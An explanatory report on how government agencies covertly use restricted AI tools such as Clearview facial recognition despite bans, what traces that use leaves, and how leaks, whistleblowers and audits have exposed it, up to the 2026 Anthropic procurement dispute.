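# Detecting covert government use of restricted AI tools

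## How restrictions on government AI are evaded and where use leaves traces

Many governments limit how their own agencies may use artificial intelligence. The best-known limits concern facial recognition, software that compares faces in recorded images or live camera feeds with a collection of known faces. San Francisco passed the first ban by a US city in May 2019. Five years later, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont that had voted to bar their police from using such tools, according to MacMillan (2024) in The Washington Post. Some officers in those places kept using them.

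An AI tool is restricted for an agency if a law, an internal policy, a procurement order or the vendor's terms forbid the agency to use it or limit how it may do so. Use is covert if the agency does not disclose it to the body or the public entitled to know, whether or not the agency's leaders are aware of it. How to detect such use depends a good deal on the kind of rule and how it is evaded.

### Kinds of restriction

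An outright ban covers every purpose. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, no city department may "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or information obtained from it. A detective can therefore break the law by asking for a name the software produced, even without using the software. The code's definition, which dates from the June 2019 ordinance, broadly covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by the face (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Administrative Code*, 2019).

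A department that receives a match by accident does not breach the ban, provided it did not ask for the match and logs it in its annual surveillance report. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves from the rules for an investigation by certifying in writing that they need a particular tool. In December 2019 the Board added more exceptions in a second ordinance, also titled *Administrative Code* (2019). A department may keep a product with built-in face recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature, nobody can delete it, the department acquired the product for another purpose, and nobody uses the feature. The amendment also worded the ban to cover technology "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", so it is unclear whether the ban, read literally, covers an officer's own phone.

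The enforcement provisions are weak. A person affected by a violation may sue the city only after giving written notice, and only if the department has not corrected the matter within 30 days. A court can then issue an injunction, a declaration or an order to comply, and the city pays a winning plaintiff's legal fees. The enforcement section provides for no fines or damages. A draft clause would have made knowing misuse of city-owned surveillance tools a misdemeanour, but the section the Board re-enacted in December does not include it.

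Elsewhere people disagree about what a ban covers. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get results from other agencies or businesses. Pittsburgh's ordinance expressly exempts databases and programs that other government bodies run. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought the department could accept matches from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), read the same ban as forbidding officers to spend any working time on facial recognition, which would make accepting those matches a breach.

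A conditional ordinance permits a tool if the agency meets certain conditions. For licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and most other surveillance equipment, San Francisco requires an impact report, a written policy, a public hearing and a vote of the Board. An agency breaches the ordinance if it uses a tool without that approval, or for a purpose or in a place that the approved policy does not cover. In March 2024 voters loosened these rules for the police, but left the face recognition ban in place. The police may now use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy, and may keep using it afterwards unless the Board rejects the policy. An undeclared police tool may therefore be lawful for its first year. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reported that the Board was due to consider another bill in July 2026 that would reduce oversight.

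Police departments enforce internal policies through their own chain of command. A month after San Francisco's vote, MuckRock, a news site built on public records requests, found that one sentence in the Pittsburgh police's policy on video recording equipment ruled out facial recognition programs. Austin's police said they had decided against the technology but had no written policy. A chief who issues such a limit can also withdraw it, and MuckRock noted that these limits lack the outside enforcement that a law has.

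A draft policy did not stop Milwaukee police from using facial recognition. The city's Fire and Police Commission learned of the continued use from police leaders at a meeting in February 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). Less than a day later, the chief announced a ban. The ban was a department directive to all members, FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned* reported, so it too is an internal policy.

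Limits on data sharing leave a tool in place but restrict who may search it. Nebraska's Department of Motor Vehicles lets police in the city of Lincoln search its face database, but only through two named employees and only for active cases. The data's owner enforces such a rule, since it can see the searches. These limits do not always work. San Francisco tightened its rules on licence-plate data from Flock Safety, a camera company, in October 2026, after similar existing laws had failed to prevent questionable searches (Sturm, 2026, *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*).

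A procurement exclusion binds the officials who make purchases. San Francisco's purchasing officers may not acquire surveillance technology unless the Board has appropriated money for it. The US government's order against products of the AI company Anthropic is another such exclusion. The purchase itself is the breach, so the officials who control spending are the natural enforcers. Under vendor terms of use, the seller restricts the buyer. Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of photos scraped from the web, forbids police customers to share their access outside the agency. Only Clearview can enforce this term, and it risks losing the customer if it does.

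### Ways of hiding use

An agency can get around a purchasing rule by using a tool on a free trial. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. In its June 2021 report, *Facial Recognition Technology*, ten agencies reported using commercial face search services on free trials, some of them Clearview's. The Postal Inspection Service's trial with another vendor, Vigilant Solutions, lasted about ten months.

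In a proxy search, another agency or a private body that still has the tool runs the search for the restricted agency. Austin is a well-documented example. In June 2020 its city council barred the police from using facial recognition or information obtained from it, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed police in Leander, a suburb with a Clearview account, at least six times to ask for searches. Leander sent results in at least seven other cases where it is unclear whether anyone had asked. The first exposure (the event that first made the use known outside the agency) came in May 2024, when MacMillan published the story using emails from public records requests and anonymous sources. The exposure lag (the time from the start of the use to its first exposure) was therefore two years, counted from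 the earliest known request. The closest thing to confirmation was a police spokeswoman's statement that neither department nor city officials had ever authorised such uses. Austin later rewrote its policy to ban the practice.

San Francisco officers had made similar requests, and the city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, alleged that they also used a subtler method, circulating a flier with the suspect's photo and waiting for another agency to run it. A match obtained this way would fall under the exception for matches that a department did not request. The police department called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Local police have also run proxy searches for federal agencies, according to the technology news site Techdirt, which described in July 2026 how they had searched Flock's licence-plate network for agencies that are not allowed to use it directly.

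Police can also get a facial recognition match from a private operator. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, reported that Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after the Peppermill casino's own system matched his face, and that the ACLU and the Innocence Project have since joined his lawsuit. In a city with a ban, the same arrangement would let police get a name without running a search themselves. When San Francisco voted on its ban, Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, pointed out that the law does not stop companies from running such systems or sharing footage with investigators.

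Sometimes an agency already has the restricted tool as part of a product it may lawfully own. The Pentagon's police force was using BriefCam, a video analysis system, in March 2020, and its officials told GAO that the face recognition component was turned off. No evidence suggests otherwise, but only a setting separated permitted use from restricted use.

An agency can also pay for a tool through another organisation. If a contractor holds the licence, the agency's accounts show only the contractor. Immigration and Customs Enforcement openly told GAO that it was helping to fund a face search system that a county intelligence centre in Pennsylvania would own. An agency could use the same arrangement to conceal its use of a restricted tool.

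Classification and weaker secrecy labels hide the records of a tool's use without changing the use itself. For example, the public version of GAO's report omits how much agencies used Clearview and Vigilant because some agencies deemed that information sensitive.

An agency can use any of these methods to deceive outsiders, and an officer can use them without the chief's knowledge. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, deliberately conceal their use of facial recognition, although the tool is not banned. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that the department attaches the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result. By contrast, GAO found that 13 of the 14 federal agencies that used outside systems for criminal investigations did not know which systems their staff were using. One agency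 told GAO that its employees used none, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches. The officials who gave the first answer may have been sincere. Asking headquarters about covert use can therefore produce a sincere but false denial, even when officials are legally required to answer truthfully.

### One search, five traces

Suppose a detective in a city that bans government use of face recognition has a shop camera's still of a thief's face. On Monday evening she uploads it to a commercial face search service through an account her department pays for. The service returns a dozen candidates. She picks one, checks his address and arrests him on Thursday.

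The vendor's servers now hold a usage log of who ran which query, when, and for what stated reason. Real systems keep such records. Nebraska's motor vehicle department can see which images each user of its database has accessed, and the Miami police gave The Washington Post logs covering 2,500 searches over four years.

Her department's financial records hold an invoice and probably a contract. Its email system holds the message that opened her account and the one she used to send the winning photo to her partner.

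The criminal case file should also record the search so that the defence can contest the match, but often it doesn't. The Washington Post found reports in which officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", and in Miami only 1 in 16 people arrested after a search learned that police had used the software.

The only remaining trace is what the detective and her partner remember. The suspect may also know, if someone in the interview room lets slip that "the computer" found him, as happened to some of the wrongly arrested people in the Post's reporting. But memories fade, and when staff at one federal agency had to answer GAO's questions from memory, its officials could not promise that the answers were complete.

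Now let the detective, or her department, hide the search.

| Way of hiding it | What disappears or misleads | Where the search still shows |
|---|---|---|
| She signs up for a free trial | The payment record: there is no invoice | The vendor's log; the sign-up email, unless she uses a private address |
| She asks a neighbouring force to run the photo | The payment record; the vendor's log names the neighbour's officer | Emails at both forces, unless she telephones |
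| She takes a match from the shop's own system | The payment record and the vendor's log, which both point to the shop | The shop's files and staff; her report, if she writes down where the name came from |
| She switches on a face search feature in the department's video software | The payment record, which shows a permitted product | The software's settings and log |
| She uses a contractor's licence | The payment record, and perhaps the vendor's log, which name the contractor | The contractor's books; emails with the contractor |
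| Her agency classifies the tool | Nothing, but outsiders lose access to the records | People who know, and inspectors with clearance |

These evasion methods affect payment records most, and none of them directly changes the case file. The detective obscures the AI use there herself through the wording of her report, as do officers in cities without a ban.

A single search can also combine these methods. The US Park Police once asked a state agency to help identify a dead person by facial recognition, and the state agency ran the search on a free trial. Neither agency would have had an invoice for the search, though nothing about it was sinister and the Park Police told GAO about it.

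### What the known cases leave out

Every known case of covert use left a trace that somebody could find. Austin's came out because officers asked by email. If they had telephoned, the public records requests would have found much less. The Washington Post sought records from more than 100 police departments that had already acknowledged using facial recognition, so its sample excluded departments that deny using it. Only 30 supplied arrest records. The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) quotes its warning that they "are probably a small sample of the problem", because most departments need not disclose their use of the technology.

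So the number of known cases is weak evidence of how common covert use is. Twenty known cases could mean 25 in total if four in five come to light, or 400 if one in twenty does, and nobody has a good estimate of that fraction. The average exposure lag is misleading for a similar reason, since a lag can be measured only after the use is exposed. A use that began in 2020 and is still secret is left out of the average, although it has already run longer than Austin's.

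Official counts of zero violations need the same care. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for late January lists 0 searches that broke policy so far that year. That figure may well be right, but a department can count only the searches it knows about, and it would miss any that an officer ran on a private trial account.

### Finding out is not enforcing

Exposing a violation allows someone to act on it, but often no one is required to. San Francisco's police spokesman conceded that officers' requests had broken the ordinance, yet the department faced no consequences from the city. The law makes this outcome likely. It gives the city 30 days to correct a violation before anyone can sue, and if the violation was a single search that ended months ago, there is little left for a court to forbid.

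GAO's survey had more effect, though it shows the same gap. GAO recommended that the 13 agencies track which outside systems their staff use and assess the risks. The FBI, the Marshals Service and the Secret Service had set up tracking by the end of 2022, and by August 2023 the Fish and Wildlife Service had closed its accounts with the one outside service it used. GAO can follow up on its recommendations but cannot enforce them. As of March 2026, almost five years after the report, it still listed the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives as having no tracking in place. Both said they were waiting for a final Justice Department policy, which was on hold.

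## Leaked client lists and account data

An agency that avoids invoices or writes vague reports still can't easily delete a vendor's records, but outsiders almost never see them. The best-known exception began on 26 February 2020, when Clearview AI told its customers that an intruder had "gained unauthorized access" to its client list. The intruder also got the number of accounts and searches, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Dystopian future’* (2020). The next day, BuzzFeed News' *Clearview’s Facial Recognition App Has Been Used By The Justice Department* named many of the users, based on company documents from an anonymous source.

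### What the Clearview data held

Clearview sold access to its face search software, which by then drew on more than 3 billion pictures copied from Facebook, Instagram and other sites without permission. Most users paid nothing, and paid access was cheap by the standards of police equipment. Fort Wayne, Indiana, had a one-year contract for $4,000, and Chicago paid $49,875 for 30 people to use the software for two years.

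The leaked documents were closer to a summary of accounts than to a full usage log. For each of about 2,900 institutions, they recorded the number of logins, the number of searches and the date of the last search. After excluding institutions with no account or no searches, BuzzFeed News counted 2,228 organisations in 27 countries, which had run nearly 500,000 searches. Government Technology's *Hack Exposes Government Clients of Facial Recognition Firm* reported that Clearview had told customers in a memo that the intruder had not reached their search histories. So the figures show that New York City police ran more than 11,000 searches, but not whose faces they searched for or why.

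In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published a second round of data, covering only public bodies in the United States. The 1,803 bodies listed had more than 7,000 users and almost 340,000 searches between 2018 and February 2020. These totals are lower than in the first round because they exclude companies and foreign organisations. Besides police forces, the list included Washington state's Department of Fish and Wildlife, Iowa's public defender and two high schools. A third article, BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021), added 88 public bodies in 24 other countries, with nearly 14,000 searches.

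### Why there was no contract to find

Much of this use had gone unnoticed because of how Clearview sold its software. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, any officer could sign up for a free trial without asking a supervisor. An email to police in Lakeland, Florida, advertised "No strings attached" and one-minute installation. Most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days, and the company urged officers to test the software on friends and family. It hoped they would then press their departments to buy it, much as Slack and Dropbox spread from individual employees to their companies.

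A free trial leaves no invoice and needs no tender or contract, so no purchasing officer or lawyer has a reason to look at the tool. A council member who read every contract the city had signed would have found no record of the trial.

Free trials also let an agency truthfully say it has no contract when its staff have used the tool. When BuzzFeed News asked about searches by staff of Alabama's attorney general, a spokesperson replied that the office "had no contracts with Clearview AI". The University of Minnesota gave a similar answer about its campus police, though it conceded that individual officers might have been offered trials. The New York City police had no contract either, despite running more searches than any other organisation on the list. Their spokesperson said that the department's practices neither authorised such services nor specifically prohibited them.

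This gap has since narrowed. After March 2020 Clearview began requiring a superior to approve trials and an administrator to monitor use. In 2021 Utah's legislature passed a bill that barred state agencies from accepting free trials from companies like Clearview. In May 2022 the company settled a privacy lawsuit that the ACLU and other groups had brought in Illinois. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*, Clearview agreed to stop giving trial accounts to individual officers without their employers' knowledge or approval. The first clause of the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* is less specific. It bars access for government employees who are "not acting in their official capacity", and a detective working on a real case without the chief's knowledge could argue that this clause, taken by itself, does not apply.

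### Checking the list against the agencies

For the April 2021 article, reporters asked all 1,803 bodies whether they had used Clearview. They also filed more than 140 public records requests and obtained the company's marketing emails and its correspondence with officers. According to BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, they corrected misspelled names and agencies listed in the wrong state, and removed any body they could not confirm existed.

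In the current version of the article, 337 bodies confirmed that employees had tried or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not respond. An earlier version, which FlowingData's *Public agencies using facial recognition software without oversight* (2021) quoted on 6 April, has 335 confirmations and 1,161 bodies that did not respond. Biometric Update's *Thousands of face biometrics searches without oversight enabled by Clearview market strategy* gives the same earlier figures. Both versions add up to 1,706, so the change amounts to two bodies moving from "did not respond" to "confirmed", probably because they answered after publication. The remaining 97 bodies fit none of the three groups, presumably because they replied without giving a clear answer, as the FBI did when it declined to comment on its investigative tools.

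Among the 547 bodies that gave a clear answer, 62% confirmed use. These bodies may not be typical, so that share can't reliably be applied to the whole list, which would give about 1,100 users. The true share would be higher if agencies kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, and lower if small departments that had never heard of Clearview didn't bother to reply. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

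Only 19% of the public bodies on the whole list confirmed that their employees had tried the tool. This is the most reliable of the percentages because it rests on the agencies' own admissions. However accurate the leaked data is, employees of at least 337 public bodies tried the tool.

If all 210 denials were true and every other entry on the list were correct, 1,593 of the 1,803 bodies, or 88%, would have used Clearview. Even if accepted in full, the denials contradict only 12% of the list. But 88% is not a good estimate of actual use, because it counts every silent agency as a user, though the real share could be higher if some of the denials are wrong.

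There is good reason to suspect that some of the 210 agencies that stood by their denials are mistaken. Officials at 69 other bodies first told reporters that their employees had not used the software, then looked further and found that they had. If those 69 now count among the confirmations, then 279 bodies originally said no, a quarter of them wrongly, and the share of confirmations based on first answers would have been 49% instead of 62%. Some of the 210 may not have looked as hard.

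### Denials that did not hold

Police in Chula Vista, California, insisted that they did not use facial recognition. "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own," said Eric Thunberg, a captain in the investigations division. After a more thorough search, Thunberg found that a few officers had signed up in 2019 to investigate threats against schools, and he told reporters that the department would otherwise never have known. Police in Tacoma, Washington, also denied using Clearview before discovering that one officer had run nearly 800 searches on a year-long free trial.

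Agencies abroad also changed their answers about using the software. Finland's National Bureau of Investigation denied any use, then confirmed a few weeks later that its officers had run nearly 120 searches. In Canada, a spokesperson for Saskatchewan's Ministry of Justice said employees had not used the software, but changed the answer after follow-up questions about the more than 70 searches in the data.

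Most of these officials probably believed their first answer and changed it because they were asked a specific question. A chief who hears that the department's staff ran 800 searches has a reason to ask every detective, whereas a chief who is asked a general question about facial recognition may just answer from memory.

GAO's survey of federal agencies offers a comparison, because it relied on general questions and covered almost the same period. Ten agencies told GAO that they had used Clearview. BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* identified five others that had denied using it but appear in the leaked data: the Capitol Police, the US Probation Office, the Pentagon's police force, the Transportation Security Administration and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's spokesperson did not explain the discrepancy, but noted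 that agencies had reported their own use and had several chances to correct their answers. Two months before GAO published, the IRS and the Pentagon force had acknowledged to reporters that some employees might have tried the software, so for those two agencies at least, the leak looks more reliable than the survey. For the other three, it remains unclear which record is right.

### From a name on the list to a broken rule

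The leak mainly exposed undisclosed use of a tool that nobody had yet restricted, so most agencies on the list were not breaking a ban. In at least two places, however, officers kept using it after someone had told them to stop.

Alameda, California, is the clearer case. Its city council voted to ban facial recognition in December 2019. Alameda police ran nearly 550 Clearview searches in all and kept using the software until at least February 2020 without city officials' knowledge. BuzzFeed News first exposed this in April 2021, 16 months after the vote. John Knox White, a council member, accepted the finding and called it "extremely troubling" that emails showed police using the technology after the vote. The city manager and council members were investigating when the article appeared.

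Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, had been paying Clearview customers, but they ended the arrangement and imposed an internal moratorium on 11 February 2020 after the company failed to comply fully with an audit. Officers kept using the software after the ban and signed up for free trials. BuzzFeed News exposed this on 27 February, about two weeks after the ban, and a department spokesperson confirmed it. The article reported no disciplinary action.

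In Los Angeles, by contrast, the exposure came before the ban and helped to produce it. More than 25 police officers and investigators had run nearly 475 searches by early 2020, which a deputy chief later called "not authorized". The department banned commercial facial recognition that November, after reporters asked about the searches.

Whether an agency broke a ban depends on when it used the tool. New Jersey barred its law enforcement agencies from using Clearview in January 2020. The leaked data include users in the state attorney general's own office and more than 7,800 searches by the Bergen County Sheriff's Office, which denies having used the software. These totals don't show whether anyone broke the ban, because every search may have come before it. The date of each account's last search would help. The leaked documents contained such dates, but the public table gives only a range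 for the number of searches.

Even a search made after a ban may not be the kind of use the ban was meant to prevent. Some searches were demonstrations at trade shows, and others were officers looking up colleagues. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, tested the software on personal photos and got no matches. A policy that limits facial recognition in investigations might allow such a test. But San Francisco's ban forbids departments even to "access" the technology, so a trial account might violate it before anyone uploads a photo.

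### How far to trust a leak

BuzzFeed News said in 2020 that it had authenticated the documents, but did not explain how. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed them in 2021. In 2020, however, its lawyer had complained of "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information", which suggests that the documents were not forged. In its breach notice, Clearview also described a stolen client list with numbers of accounts and searches, which is much of what the documents contained.

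Better evidence comes from Australia. In February 2020 the federal police said they did not use Clearview, although the data showed more than 100 searches by people associated with the force, some as late as January. In 2021 the force told BuzzFeed News that members of a child protection centre it leads had run a trial from 2 December 2019 to 22 January 2020. The reporters had therefore correctly reported searches in January well before the police admitted any use. One match cannot verify all 1,803 entries, and the misspelled names show that the data contain errors. But the match and the 337 confirmations together make wholesale fabrication very unlikely.

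The leaked data were 14 months old by the time of the April 2021 article, when Clearview was claiming that 3,100 law enforcement agencies had used its product. The officer in Tacoma had continued for about nine months after the records stopped. The data's age particularly limits their use for checking bans. On the day of the first article, the ACLU (2020) named seven cities and towns that had banned government use of facial recognition, not counting Alameda. The leak cannot show whether police obeyed later bans, such as Austin's.

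Everyone who cites these numbers depends on one source and one newsroom. Techdirt's *Documents Show Hundreds Of Cops Have Run Clearview Searches* reports that Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that the reporters had released their interpretation of the data but not the data. Outsiders therefore can't recount the searches or check how the reporters assigned users to agencies. Repetition can make this evidence look stronger than it is. For example, the New York Civil Liberties Union announced that the investigation "confirms" thousands of searches by the city's transit authority, although the reporters had warned that an agency's presence on the list did not mean they had confirmed its use.

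The ACLU described the list as reportedly obtained through a security flaw, and Biometric Update thought that the 2021 list came largely from the breach. It is not publicly known whether the anonymous source was the intruder. Either way, a city cannot rely on theft from its vendors for oversight, and an official who wants to punish a violation may need lawfully obtained evidence.

Agencies often supplied that evidence themselves after reporters questioned them. Finland's investigators reported a possible data breach to the country's data protection ombudsman because of reporters' questions. Regulators in Sweden and Canada found that police use of Clearview had broken the law.

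### Leaks from other vendors

Hacking Team, a spyware company based in Milan, suffered a more revealing leak. It sold governments software for secretly taking over phones and computers, though it was not an AI vendor. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, including emails, invoices and source code. The files included an invoice to Sudan's intelligence service for 480,000 euros.

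Hacking Team's files could support much stronger conclusions than Clearview's account data, for two reasons. First, Hacking Team's customers paid, so outsiders could compare the names on its client list with invoices and correspondence. Clearview's trial users left no invoices, so reporters had to spend months asking agencies. Second, the intruder put Hacking Team's files online, where researchers and reporters could check one another's readings, though this also made the attack tools available to anyone.

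No comparable client list from an AI vendor appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, though several leaks were similar in some respects. In May 2025, *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more* (Lee, 2025) presented a long list of potential customers compiled from 410 gigabytes of hacked data, but TeleMessage archives messages and is not an AI company. The Daily Dot reported that hackers also took customer records with agency names from Lexipol, which supplies policy manuals to police departments, but those records don't concern an AI tool either.

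*Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (Defense One, 2025) reports that Vanderbilt University researchers used internal papers on AI from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, to describe propaganda campaigns and data profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The papers suggest that the company worked with Chinese intelligence, party and military officials, though GovConExec (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed direct government control. They are evidence of a relationship with the state, but they do not list customers with their accounts and searches. A leak at Flock, the licence-plate camera company, exposed individual searches but no client list. Breached.Company (2026) reported that search engines had indexed officers' reasons for running plate searches, and sometimes the plates themselves.

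The nearest recent equivalent is a leaked list of the surveillance tools available to a customer, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which the news site 404 Media published in July 2026. The list includes Clearview. In *clearview*, Techdirt's collected posts on the company, Cushing and Masnick noted that the document apparently dated from 2024 and might be out of date. The list offers access to Clearview "under specific circumstances" but does not explain them. Such a list can show what an agency's staff may use, but officials wrote it, so it would leave out any tool they did not know about or preferred not to put in writing.

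## Whistleblowers and sources inside agencies

When officials leave a tool off a list, their staff may know about it. An employee who wants to report covert use can go through an official channel, such as an inspector general, whose job includes receiving complaints. She can also talk to a journalist, but she may lose her job, and passing on classified information is usually a crime.

### Official channels for US intelligence staff

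The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 mainly created an official procedure for staff of US intelligence agencies to take complaints to Congress. Despite the act's name, protection from reprisal came later.

Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications, finds colleagues using a forbidden AI model. She first takes the matter to the inspector general of the NSA, the Defense Department or the intelligence community. Her complaint must be an "urgent concern", which broadly means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. A difference of opinion about public policy does not qualify.

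The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If so, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on an inaccurate version, the analyst may contact the committees herself, but she must first give notice through the inspector general and follow security instructions for contacting them.

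If nothing delays it, a complaint reaches Congress in three weeks, and it may never reach the public. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine because Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern, although the inspector general had found that it was. Congress has since given inspectors general the authority to decide that question. Breaking a statute clearly fits the definition of an urgent concern, but many restrictions on AI are only internal memos, and an analyst reporting covert AI use that violates a memo would have to argue that the violation is a "serious or flagrant problem".

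Employees who use these channels have legal protection, but it is hard to enforce. A presidential directive of 2012 and later statutes forbid intelligence agencies from punishing them or taking away their security clearances for doing so. An employee who suffers reprisals can complain to an inspector general and then ask a panel of other inspectors general for a review, but the 2014 statute gives her no right to sue. None of these rules protects an employee who gives classified information to a reporter.

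The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 can protect most civilian federal staff even when they go to the press, provided that no statute or classification order forbids the disclosure. The Supreme Court applied it in 2015 to Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to marshals on flights. City police officers, like those who ran the searches in Alameda, depend instead on state law and the First Amendment. But the Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A detective whose job is to review face searches might therefore have no constitutional protection for a memo reporting an illegal one.

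A bill in Congress would add protection specific to AI, but probably not for government staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. As introduced, it would bar employers from retaliating against workers who report AI security flaws or violations of federal law involving AI. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to federal court.

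The bill defines an employer as a "person" in commerce who pays someone for work, and does not mention government agencies. Courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government, so the bill probably would not protect the NSA analyst. But it probably would protect an engineer at the company that supplied the model, who may know just as much about who is using it.

### Official channels in the European Union

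Directive 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, protects employees in both the public and private sectors. An employee can report inside her organisation or directly to an outside authority that her country has designated. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, though an outside authority may take six months in justified cases.

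Unlike the NSA analyst, she can sometimes go to the press with legal protection, such as when she has reported to the outside authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve nothing. If her employer then demotes her and she goes to court, the court presumes the demotion was retaliation unless the employer proves it had other grounds.

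The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including public procurement and data protection, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the act. The directive would protect a police employee who reported live facial recognition that breaks the AI Act, but an employee who reported a breach of a purely internal policy would be protected only if her country's own law went further.

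The directive also leaves national security to the member states. It excludes reports about procurement with defence or security aspects unless specific EU rules cover that procurement, and it does not override national laws on classified information. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence officer in the EU who discovered a forbidden model would therefore depend almost entirely on national law.

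### Who hears first

Official channels have so far been a poor way for the public to find out about covert use. The cases in Austin, Raleigh and Alameda first came out through the press, as did the NSA case below, and none began with a complaint to an inspector general or a comparable authority. Those channels may still work, since a successful complaint may end with a quiet order to stop and a classified letter to a committee, neither of which outsiders would see. Staff also raise concerns inside their own agency, as a police captain in New Orleans did about live face alerts.

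In 2013, while working for an NSA contractor, Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of classified files. Using those files, The Guardian reported that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had collected webcam images from 1.8 million Yahoo accounts over six months in 2008 and had experimented with automatic facial recognition. The New York Times reported in May 2014 that, according to documents from 2011, the NSA was intercepting millions of images a day, about 55,000 of them good enough for facial recognition.

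GCHQ's programme began about six years before it was exposed, and the NSA's at least three. Snowden's files revealed secret use of facial recognition, but neither agency was subject to a ban on the technology like San Francisco's. The NSA defended its work in general terms, and the United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act. He had been a contractor, and Congress did not extend statutory protection against reprisal to intelligence contractors until 2018.

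### The order against Anthropic

Inside sources again gave information about the NSA in 2026, this time without any published files. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

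On 27 February, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, but allowed it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week.

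The formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on two procurement laws, known as Sections 3252 and 4713, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Days later the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent commanders a memo giving them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The California court dates the memo 5 March, but CBS News, which obtained it, gives 6 March in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant exemptions, for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, a Reuters story published by Firstpost, added that exemptions could last beyond the removal period "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

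On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the two February orders and the section 3252 designation. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Anthropic's products, and it took effect only after seven days (Lin 2026). On 2 April, the seventh day, Davies signed a second memo. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), it was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", and it restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Davies probably reissued the memo so that it would not rest on the designation Lin had blocked.

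On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So in mid-April Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could still sell to the rest of the government.

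### What the sources disclosed about Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited access to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named. On 19 April, Axios was the first to report, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using the model despite the blacklist. If the NSA began using it on the day it was announced, the use went unreported for 12 days, but the sources gave no start date.

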